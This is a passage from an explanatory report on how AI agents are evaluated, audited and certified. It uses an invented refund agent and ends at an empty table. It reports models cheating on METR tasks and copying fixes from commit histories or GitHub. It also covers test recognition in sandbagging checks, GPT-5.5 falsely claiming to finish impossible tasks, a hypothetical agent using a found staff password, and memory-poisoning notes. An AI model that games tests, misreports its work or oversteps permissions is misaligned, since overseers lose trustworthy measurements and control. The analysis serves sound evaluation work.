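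METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding the cheating runs raises the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes raises it to over 270 hours, although METR considers its tasks unreliable for estimates above 16 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the 11.3-hour estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting the cheating runs as successes would put it far ahead of Opus 4.6.

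Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the agent did the work. But a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so the score may understate what it can do, which matters to an assessor worried about dangerous capabilities. Discarding runs with cheating avoids guessing, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Counting those runs as successes credits the model with work it never did, though in a test of hacking ability the shortcut may be what the assessor wants to measure.

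A rule chosen in advance isn't enough, because METR had one and still did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. As with Claude Opus 4.6, the verdict depended on judgement because the measurement had failed.

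Deciding which runs count as cheating also takes judgement. Language models, keyword searches and METR's staff flag suspicious runs, and several people then decide which to rescore. Human review of this kind produced the fall OpenAI described in GPT-5.4's time horizon, from about 13 hours to about 6. Two teams that both count cheating as failure could therefore publish different figures if they disagree about what cheating is. Suppose the refund tool rejects a valid claim, and the refund agent finds a staff password and uses it to pay the customer. The right person gets the right amount, so an assessor who counts only wrongful refunds would record a success.

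### Known answers and recognised tests

A model can also score well because its training data included the answers. The SWE-bench tasks and their fixes are public, and developers train their models on public code. OpenAI noticed this problem, known as contamination, when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required an option called "edit_only", which the task description did not specify. In its recorded reasoning, the model recalled that the project had added such an option around version 4.1.

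OpenAI had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a version of GPT-5.2 about every task in SWE-bench Verified, for 15 turns per task, while another model judged how much unprompted detail they gave. All three reproduced details of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task's description and fix from its identification number alone. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have leaked them, so OpenAI used a second judge to check for leaks and reviewed the examples it published by hand.

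These probes show that the models remember some tasks, but not how many points this adds to their scores. OpenAI says that models that had seen a task were more likely to solve it, but doesn't say how much more likely. Repeating the test at a second laboratory doesn't remove this advantage, because the model still remembers the same tasks.

An agent can also find the answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code. Assessors can prevent this by deleting the history and blocking internet access, but they need new tasks if a model has memorised the answers. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of memorisation in SWE-bench Pro than in its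 predecessor, but the benchmark still had hundreds of broken tasks.

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for deliberate underperformance by giving it a reason to score below 50%. The model scored 99.6%, according to OpenAI's system card, and seemed to recognise the test in 52% of the samples. It was the first OpenAI model that did not underperform on purpose in any of Apollo's tests of this kind. But a model that behaved well only because it recognised the test would also score 99.6%, so neither the score nor the recognition rate shows whether GPT-5.5 would behave the same way when it did not suspect a test.

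In one test, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

Across all of Apollo's samples, 22.1% showed the model recognizing an alignment test, compared with 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex. These figures count only recognition that the models put into words, and they depend on the scoring rule. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* explains that, after publishing its GPT-5 results, Apollo gave its grading model more precise definitions of awareness and adopted a stricter definition of deception in one test. Such rates are comparable between reports only if the definitions match.

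### What benchmarks leave out

Even a valid score from honest runs covers only what somebody chose to measure. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) compiled 1,659 records, mostly on AI agents, including 103 benchmarks. It used keyword flags to identify the benchmarks' topics, and flagged only eight of the 103 for authorisation, 11 for consequential actions and three for the security of an agent's memory.

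For the refund agent, authorisation includes whether it may open a particular order and whether the person in the chat placed that order. The payment is a consequential action because the shop may struggle to get the money back. Memory security matters if the agent keeps notes between conversations. A customer could get it to store a note that "this account is approved for all refunds", and the agent might act on that note a week later.

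The counts are rough because a keyword search will miss a benchmark that checks permissions if its designers barely mention them. Naik and colleagues also warn that the numbers describe only their corpus. But even if the true numbers were three times as high, each topic would still be missing from most of the benchmarks. Naik and colleagues single out ST-WebAgentBench, which scores whether agents complete tasks within an organisation's policies, as the closest exception among those they examined.

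More thorough scoring would help with some of this. The checklist by Zhu and colleagues recommends checking parts of the system that the task should not affect. This would catch a stray refund to another customer, but not an agent that opens two strangers' orders before paying the right person, because reading an order changes nothing in the database. To catch that, the assessor needs a log of every tool call. Such checks matter more if newer models overstep more often, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that it tends to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks more than GPT-5.5 does.

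An average score can also hide how an agent's failures are distributed. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A buyer could therefore find the agent excellent or useless, depending on which group their work resembles. METR does not publish a time horizon for 99% reliability, because an accurate one would need many more tasks. Its tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and results that software can check. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

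### A better-built benchmark

Benchmark designers can answer many of these criticisms. For the 110 tasks in *GameEngineBench*, La, Jo and colleagues (2026) removed working features from nine video-game projects and asked coding agents to put them back. They tested eleven combinations of model and harness on each task, for a total of 1,210 submissions.

The agents had no access to the internet or the projects' version history. The hidden tests were not on the machine while they worked, so they could not overwrite them. After each agent finished, the grading software copied its work to a fresh machine, added the tests and ran the game. In 71 tasks, the run included a simulated network of players, because a feature can work on the game's server and still fail to reach the other players' screens.

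La and colleagues regraded all 1,210 submissions on fresh machines. Ten of the 11,307 individual test results changed, but every verdict stayed the same. This shows that the grading is stable, though no outside team has confirmed it yet. La and colleagues also confirmed that the reference solution to every task passes, so no task is impossible.

La and colleagues checked whether the tests catch bad work by grading 567 copies of correct solutions, each with one deliberate fault. The tests rejected 550 of them, or 97%. The tests would probably do worse on unfamiliar faults, because La and colleagues had used the same faulty copies to find and fix weak tests. Without the more demanding tests that run the full game, every configuration would have scored 12.7 to 20.9 percentage points higher on real submissions, and one version of Claude Opus 4.8 would have moved from fourth place to second.

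Two experts reviewed 195 graded submissions and upheld every verdict. Both experts reviewed 30 of these, initially agreeing on 27 and settling the other three by discussion. They disagreed because of ambiguous instructions and uncertainty about how to interpret what the game did. The 195 submissions come from only 39 tasks, and a faulty test can affect every submission for its task, so the sample is effectively smaller than 195. Even with no faulty task found among the 39, about 7% of all tasks could still be faulty.

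The same checks would probably have revealed some of SWE-bench Verified's faults earlier. For instance, a review of correct fixes that the tests had rejected would have shown that the tests required "get_annotation". GameEngineBench is less well protected against contamination. Its projects are public, so a model may have seen the original code in training even though it could not look it up during the test.

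The identical verdicts also concern the grading, not the agents. Each configuration attempted each task once, and La and colleagues say the agents' work varies between attempts, so a laboratory that reran the agents could get different scores. The best configuration solved 46.4% of the tasks (confidence interval 37.3% to 55.5%), and the differences among the top four were not statistically significant. Outsiders can use the released tests and grading software on new submissions, but they cannot search the original agents' step-by-step records for cheating because La and colleagues do not release them.

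Much of this method would also work for the refund agent. Before testing the real agent, an assessor could build several faulty ones, including one that pays twice, one that never pays and one that opens other customers' orders, and confirm that the scoring software gives each one a failing score. The assessor would still need to decide how many wrongful refunds are acceptable. Tests with scripted customers also would not show whether anyone at the shop reads the escalated cases.

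## Where audits and certificates fall short for agents

An auditor can find out whether anyone at a shop reads the cases its refund agent escalates by interviewing the staff, reading the log of those cases and checking how long customers waited. But audits of AI differ widely in what they examine, so a buyer who sees only the word "certified" cannot tell whether anybody tested the agent.

### What the certificate covers

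Suppose the refund agent's sales page shows a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001. This international standard covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews it uses to run its AI work. A buyer can take the certificate to mean that an auditor found that the vendor's management system met the standard's requirements. The certificate gives no figure for how often the agent pays the wrong person. In principle, a vendor with a mediocre agent could earn it if the vendor records the agent's mistakes and has a process for dealing with them.

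Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that ISO/IEC 42001 manages risk to the organisation, whereas prEN 18286, a draft European standard for quality management, concerns risk to people outside it. If the refund agent wrongly refuses an £80 refund, the vendor risks a complaint and the customer loses £80. The two kinds of risk overlap in practice, because a vendor that harms many customers will lose business, but the vendor has less to lose when the victims are few or never find out.

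An audit can instead examine a developer's claims and practices. The AI company behind the refund agent's model might claim that it tests every new model for dangerous hacking skills before release. An auditor could check whether the tests took place as described and whether the company acted on the results. A favourable report would give the shop reason to believe those claims, as far as the auditor checked them. It would not cover the vendor's harness, the refund tool or the £100 limit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls it an "abstraction error" to treat one part of a system as if it were enough to judge the whole. The shop would make this error if it treated an audit of the model as an audit of the refund agent.

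Only a certificate for the product's behaviour would address the shop's main question. It would give the shop grounds to believe that one exact configuration stayed within a stated limit on wrongful refunds under stated test conditions. A buyer shown a certificate under AIUC-1, a scheme written for AI agents, should therefore ask whether it covers the vendor's controls, the agent's behaviour or both.

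Certification bodies hold separate accreditations for certifying people, products and management systems, and a certification scheme has to fit one of the three. According to Nannini and colleagues, prEN 18286 fits none of them cleanly, because it sets requirements for a product through the management system behind it.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits of developers also differ in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's claims.

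| Level | Access | Main work | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Runs its own tests for dangerous capabilities, tries some attacks, interviews key staff | Capabilities that take skilled elicitation to find; any deliberate concealment |
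| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals; samples of logs; records of decisions | Repeats a sample of the company's own tests, compares practice with policy, checks that the deployed model is the audited one | Problems in areas outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, training data and safety-related communications | Monitors models and computing use continuously, reviews major decisions as the company makes them | Collusion between several parties; tampered hardware or monitoring |
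| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access for several independently chosen teams, including to hardware | Verifies hardware and logs, inspects sites unannounced, offers rewards to whistleblowers | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues judge that the best current practice reaches AAL-1. Most outside assessors work from public information and products. Developers that allow more access negotiate each contract individually, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. METR's review of the verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 also relied partly on what Anthropic told it.

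The conclusions at this level are narrow. In one example from the proposal, auditors with three weeks of access "found no evidence" that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks, which is much weaker than a finding that it can't. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields would not call such an engagement an audit, but think it still adds to what a company's self-assessment can show.

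At AAL-2, the auditor reruns some of the company's own evaluations, which can expose cherry-picked results. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026 if companies invested in standard methods and in ways to protect their secrets. They estimated, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

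AAL-3 is out of reach for technical and institutional reasons. To rule out a large hidden training run, an auditor needs a reliable account of how the company used its computing power, which is hard to produce. The auditor also needs to examine valuable models without any risk of leaking them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested software that protects both sides during an evaluation, but only on small, non-production systems. Someone other than the audited company also has to fund the audit.

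AAL-4 adds tamper-evident logs, physical checks of chips and probably government involvement, because it is meant to convince a reader who assumes that the company is cheating. Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying arms-control treaties. They suggested that, if large investments began soon, AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

The levels rank confidence, not reproducibility. Two AAL-1 auditors with their own private tests could reach different conclusions about the same model without either breaking a rule. Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be reproducible "wherever feasible", but they also want auditors to choose their methods and change the scope when a problem emerges. That freedom is useful because a company cannot prepare for a test it does not foresee. An audit could combine a fixed set of tests that others can repeat with an open-ended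 search for problems those tests miss.

### Guidance written for models

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and institutions including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, develops common methods for measuring AI. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* advises evaluators, particularly third parties, to decide why they are testing, define what they want to measure, and check that the chosen benchmark measures it. Scoring should be the same for every model, but prompts may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance. Evaluators who revise their procedure during an evaluation should record what they changed, why, and how the results changed.

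Such a record would help a second assessor, but the guidance does not cover agentic evaluations, tests of safeguards, or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also excludes the interpretation of results, so an evaluator could follow all of it and still have no rule for turning a score into a verdict. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that many of its practices apply to agents too, but that agents raise further questions about reliability, harness design and the set-up of the test environment. For those questions, it refers readers to several other documents, including the checklist by Zhu and colleagues and NIST AI 800-2.

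The network links to the initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 and wrote that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". The draft covers how to set an objective, choose a benchmark that fits it and design the test procedure. The network took three design principles from it: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control.

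An assessor of the refund agent could use all of this, but the draft's full title refers to benchmark evaluations of language models. According to its introduction, which Princeton University quotes in its comments to NIST, the draft focuses on measuring "model capabilities", although many of the practices also suit other properties. Princeton urges NIST to make reliability a main objective because accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. A refund agent might decide 98% of claims correctly and still give the same customer a different answer on a second attempt.

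In an April presentation, NIST (2026) listed other work under way on agents: research on measuring them, participation in international standards, and guidelines for identifying agents and authorising their actions. The guidelines could help the shop establish which agent issued a payment and on whose authority, but not whether the payment was right.

In August, NIST published a draft method for organisations to build their own assessments, including assessments of agents. According to ANSI (2026), the American standards institute, it is an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests". A shop that builds its own test can include its actual refund policy, which makes the test more valid for that shop. But two shops that do this cannot compare their results for the same agent, and the vendor faces a new test with every buyer. NIST is also running a voluntary programme that gives the same unseen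 data to every model that enters. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will grow in four phases and that NIST cautioned against reading too much into early results. Unseen data would prevent the memorised answers that spoiled SWE-bench Verified, but the programme tests only the models, not the harness or the refund tool.

The European Union asks for more in its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, which shows developers one way to comply with the AI Act. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result comes from what the evaluator meant to test and not from a fault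 in the set-up. The "get_annotation" tests in SWE-bench Verified, for example, lack it. External validity means that the result also holds in real conditions.

These are the right properties to demand, but they don't specify a procedure, so two AI companies could each run a reproducible evaluation of a different thing. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. An evaluator who can switch off a model's safety filters may find capabilities that an evaluator without that access misses. The code also applies to the company that makes the model, not to the vendor that turns it into a refund agent.

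### Agents that choose their own tools

The vendor does have light duties under the AI Act. Nannini and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that processes refunds, for which they find the Act normally requires only transparency, such as telling customers that they are dealing with an AI system. Data protection law applies separately. The agent would count as high-risk if the vendor built it into decisions about credit or insurance.

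The EU AI Act lets providers of most high-risk systems declare conformity after an internal check, and requires a third party mainly for biometric systems and for products such as medical devices. The duties for high-risk systems now begin in December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Nannini and colleagues see a deeper problem with conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the law. It assumes that someone can test a system and show that its behaviour, though it may vary, will stay within the tested limits. Those limits are hard to draw for agents, partly because agents can do so many things. An agent with *k* tools that takes *n* steps has up to *k*<sup>*n*</sup> possible sequences of actions. With two tools and ten steps, the refund agent has at most 1,024. With 20 tools, the maximum would be about 10 trillion.

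Some agents also find new tools while they are working. Suppose the vendor lets the refund agent search an online registry for a currency converter. The assessor cannot have tested a converter added to the registry a month after the assessment, so the assessment may no longer match the set of tools the agent uses. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their suppliers, but a provider cannot sign one with a supplier the agent has not yet chosen. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues knew of no draft European standard or official guidance that dealt with this problem. They could discuss several of the drafts only in outline, because the texts were still confidential.

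Assessing an agent is less difficult than the number of possible sequences suggests. Many sequences end in the same payment, so an assessor can learn a lot from a sample. The vendor can also place limits outside the model. If the payment service itself rejects any refund above £100, no sequence of steps through that service can produce a larger one. Nannini and colleagues recommend enforcing limits this way because a model may ignore an instruction in its prompt. The agent could still pay £90 to the wrong person, but the assessor has far less to test.

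Tools that an agent chooses at run time are a harder problem, because nobody can check the limits on a service before it is identified. Restricting the verdict to a fixed list of tools would avoid this problem, but the verdict would then be little use to a buyer who wants the agent because it can find new ones.

### What the new rules require of auditors

Illinois became the first US state to require independent safety audits of AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the audits begin in 2028 and apply to developers that train the largest models and earn more than $500 million a year. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require such audits.

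The Illinois auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, assesses its internal controls and reports any material deviations. The auditor must have suitable expertise, be free of certain conflicts of interest and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The act gives no more detailed procedure than that. Assessors of AI agents have no generally accepted standards for examining behaviour, as accountants do for examining a company's books.

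The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out an earlier version of the bill in full. Under that version, the developer writes its own framework and defines its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the auditor checks whether the developer has complied. The auditor's report must describe the method and the information reviewed, and the developer must keep an unredacted copy while the model is in use and for five years afterwards. These provisions would help a second auditor, but the developer may forbid the first auditor to take notes or to copy, keep or remove material. A second auditor might therefore have a good description of the method but none of the evidence, which would make regrading impossible without the developer's help.

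California passed two related laws in September. SB 813 establishes how third-party verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. As described, both laws concern who may assess AI systems and how assessors should conduct themselves. SB 813 is only 1,669 words long, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which leaves little room for a detailed test. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, presents the law as a response to federal inaction and describes Washington as "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks.

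Signatories to the White House accord commit to working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who will assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). An auditor could do this by reading policies or by testing models, which would support very different conclusions. NPR also reports that evaluators are at a disadvantage to the companies they assess.

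None of these American measures appears to specify a test that a second auditor could repeat. Vietnam's AI law goes further by requiring, according to Cooley's summary, independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and again after significant changes.

A common test could still come from the industry. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who based it on the body that oversees American stockbrokers.

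### In defence of process audits

Audits of management and practice can be as useful as product tests, partly because test results go out of date quickly. AI systems change so often that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues. If the AI company updates the refund agent's model, last month's test results no longer apply. A process audit can establish whether the vendor always retests before accepting an update, a habit that will continue after the model changes.

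Tests of the public product also cannot find some failures. For example, Anthropic's bioweapon filters were missing from its human-feedback platforms, but an evaluator who tested only the public version would have found them working. To find the gap, someone had to ask where else people used the models and whether the filters ran there too. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at the whole organisation, including models it uses internally and never sells.

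Process audits may even be easier to reproduce than evaluations. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that evaluation results vary for more reasons as the scope widens from a model to a whole system and then to several agents working together. Written records do not vary in this way, so two auditors who check whether the vendor retested before each of its last five updates should get the same answer if the records are complete and accurate.

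But that answer concerns only the vendor's diligence. The vendor might have used a faulty checking program every time, and the auditor would still record five completed retests. Brundage and colleagues warn against auditing that becomes "a checkbox exercise", and even at AAL-1 their auditors test the system as well as reading the documents. For the refund agent, a process audit could establish that the vendor retests and that staff read the escalated cases, and a product test could establish how often the agent pays wrongly.

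### Whether companies act on outside findings

Most of the evidence that companies publish still comes from internal assessments. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm a developer's evaluations or claims and to add independent methods and expertise "where appropriate". Unless the law requires an outside assessment, the developer decides when one is appropriate.

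The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined what happened after outsiders reported a problem. It covered 449 reports on leading models, published between March 2023 and August 2026, from which researchers extracted 1,120 distinct findings. They classified 211 as adverse results that might point to a credible hazard under the developers' own safety rules. Of the 179 that met preset criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had received no specific and proportionate public response from the developer.

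A company counted as responding to a finding only if it publicly documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to that finding. The 86% of findings without a response therefore include any faults that developers fixed quietly, or announced fixing without crediting the evaluator. The share of warnings that companies ignored could be much lower, but outsiders, including customers who rely on the product, cannot tell. The other 25 findings show that outside work sometimes leads to a specific change.

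The researchers found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some effect on government policy, but only one case involved binding action.

Timing may explain part of this shortfall. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 verdict, for example, came too late to influence the model's release. The Belfer Center compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to a finding, fixing the problem and checking the fix.

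The Illinois act requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and the state attorney general can enforce the act. But the audit clause in the earlier version of the bill only requires the auditor to recommend improvements where the developer has deviated from the rules, and does not require the developer to adopt them.

A buyer can use a contract to give a failed assessment a stronger consequence. If the shop and the vendor agree beforehand that the refund agent stays off until it passes, a failure keeps it off even if the vendor rejects the criticism. The Belfer Center's figures cannot show how much difference such an agreement makes, because they do not separate findings with an agreed consequence from findings given only as advice.

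## What a standard must say about the system being assessed

If a contract requires the refund agent to pass an assessment before it is turned on, the shop and the vendor have to agree on what counts as the same agent. One language model can perform very differently depending on who hosts it, what software surrounds it and how long it may work, so the model's name is not enough to identify the agent. An assessment standard therefore has to list what the assessor must record about the system and specify which later changes make it a different system.

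### One model name, several systems

Even the choice of hosting company can greatly affect a model's score. Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026), in *IB²*, gave an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, the same 128 office tasks through two hosting companies. With the same weights, it scored 26.12 out of 100 through DeepInfra and 62.25 through CoreWeave. Tasks could include 13 images, but DeepInfra accepted only four per request. CoreWeave advertised answers of up to 262,144 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) but cut them off at 32,768. The model scored 68.27 through a third host, which met the requirements for both images and answer length. Each score comes from a single run, so chance might explain the six-point gap between CoreWeave and the third host, but it is very unlikely to explain the 36-point gap between DeepInfra and CoreWeave.

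Stenstrom and colleagues define a system by eight parts: the model version, the serving route (their term for the path through a particular host), the numerical precision, the reasoning setting, the limits on input and output, the tools, the required output format and the harness. OpenAI also asks outside evaluators to report the safeguards and the budget of turns, tokens, retries, time and money.

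The description of an agent that acts on live data also needs to cover its permissions and memory. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports the effect of one permission, internet access, on coding agents. In 71% of the early trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the published fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked internet access.

### An identity record for the refund agent

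A full record for the refund agent might contain the following entries, which are as invented as the agent.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | The AI company's model, version of 3 June 2026, requested by its full version number and not as "latest" |
| Serving route | The AI company's own service; no automatic switch to another host; numerical precision not disclosed |
| Reasoning setting | Medium |
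| Harness | Vendor's release 4.2, with a hash of its code and prompts; summarises conversations longer than 30,000 tokens |
| Tools | Order lookup 2.1 and refunds 1.7; the agent cannot add others |
| Permissions | Reads any order in the shop's database; pays up to £100 at a time, a limit that the payment service enforces |
| Memory | The current conversation only; empty at the start |
| Safeguards | Vendor's filter for manipulative messages switched on; staff receive every escalated case |
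| Budget per conversation | 20 steps, 60,000 tokens and five minutes; two retries after a failed tool call |
| Shop policy | Refund rules of 1 May 2026, included in the prompt |
| Test conditions | Copy of the shop's database; scoring software 1.3; 200 conversations on 10–12 June 2026 |

A hash is a short code computed from a file. The hash changes if anyone alters a single character of the file, so a second assessor can check that they have the same harness by comparing hashes instead of reading all of it.

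The permissions entry covers what the agent can do, which is more than the shop's policy allows. For example, nothing in the database stops the agent from opening a stranger's order. An assessor who copied the policy into this entry would hide the risk that the test should examine.

An assessor can legitimately record a detail of the system as "not disclosed". Stenstrom and colleagues point out that customers of a hosted model cannot see which software version or hardware generation runs it, although both can affect accuracy. With a closed model, whose weights the company keeps private, no outside assessor controls all three of the route, the precision and the limits. If the record shows these gaps, a second assessor who gets a different result at least knows where to look for the cause.

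The record should also identify the scoring software, which can change the result even though it isn't part of the agent. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of agents run from Princeton University. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, HAL's general-purpose harness trailed a specialised one by 13 points. The scoring program had run on only 51% of the general-purpose harness's conversations, because many ended in a way that did not trigger scoring, and HAL had stored the unscored ones as failures. When Liu scored all the conversations, the gap closed. HAL's maintainers confirmed the error.

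### How much the set-up changes the result

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs it, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the scores come from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations (compaction).

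| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, but at the "max" setting the harnesses still differ by almost 36 points. Changing the reasoning setting moved the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about three in the Provider Adapter, so an assessor can't interpret a score without a record of both the harness and the setting. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run at $10,000, yet the published costs for Astra range from about $17,000 to almost $50,000, a difference the policy doesn't account for. A record should therefore include both the spending limit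 and what the assessor actually spent.

Readers can easily lose track of which harness produced a score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison put Astra's 99.9% against the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) makes it fairly clear why the harness matters so much in these games. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game afresh every turn. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the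 output tokens. OpenAI gains from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

Which harness works better can also depend on the model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse harness and OpenAI's models with SeeAct. More reasoning didn't reliably improve accuracy, which was the same or lower at the higher reasoning setting in 21 of 36 comparisons.

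HAL's team later found a larger effect on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from the original code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the harness HAL had built for the benchmark and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. HAL's entry *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists 33% with the general-purpose harness. But the older Opus 4.1 did almost ten points worse with Claude Code than with HAL's harness. The team wasn't sure why, but suspected that Anthropic had tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code.

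Changing even one component of the harness can change a system's score. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) to 20,480 tokens and ran it on 169 programming tasks under two configurations of the same harness. The model solved 72 tasks when the harness shortened old tool results and responded to stalled work, and 43 when the harness kept the full conversation in order.

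The token budget has a similar effect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a cyber range, a simulated network for measuring hacking skill. OpenAI reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so a score from such a test is a lower bound on what the model can do. An assessor who stopped at 10 million tokens could honestly report that the model was much less skilled at hacking.

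Liu and Han provide the best evidence that harnesses may matter less than others report. They ran seven models through three commercial or widely used coding harnesses, then reran the same combinations unchanged. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a median of 13% of tasks changed outcome when the harness was swapped, and the median was the same when nothing was changed. On a larger set of tasks, they could show that eight of twelve differences between harnesses were within five points. Much of what others attribute to a harness may therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

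But there were exceptions. With one Qwen model, the OpenCode harness trailed the other two by eight to nine points, and it did not continue the model's answers after they hit a length limit. With a DeepSeek model, it led one of the others by 14 points. The very large effects elsewhere probably arise when a harness doesn't give the model something the task needs. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness, for example, didn't give the model its earlier reasoning. An assessor can't tell whether a model and harness have such a problem together from their names alone.

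### Matching the harness to the claim

OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim and recommends a different harness for each. The last column gives examples for the refund agent.

| Claim | Harness | Example |
|---|---|---|
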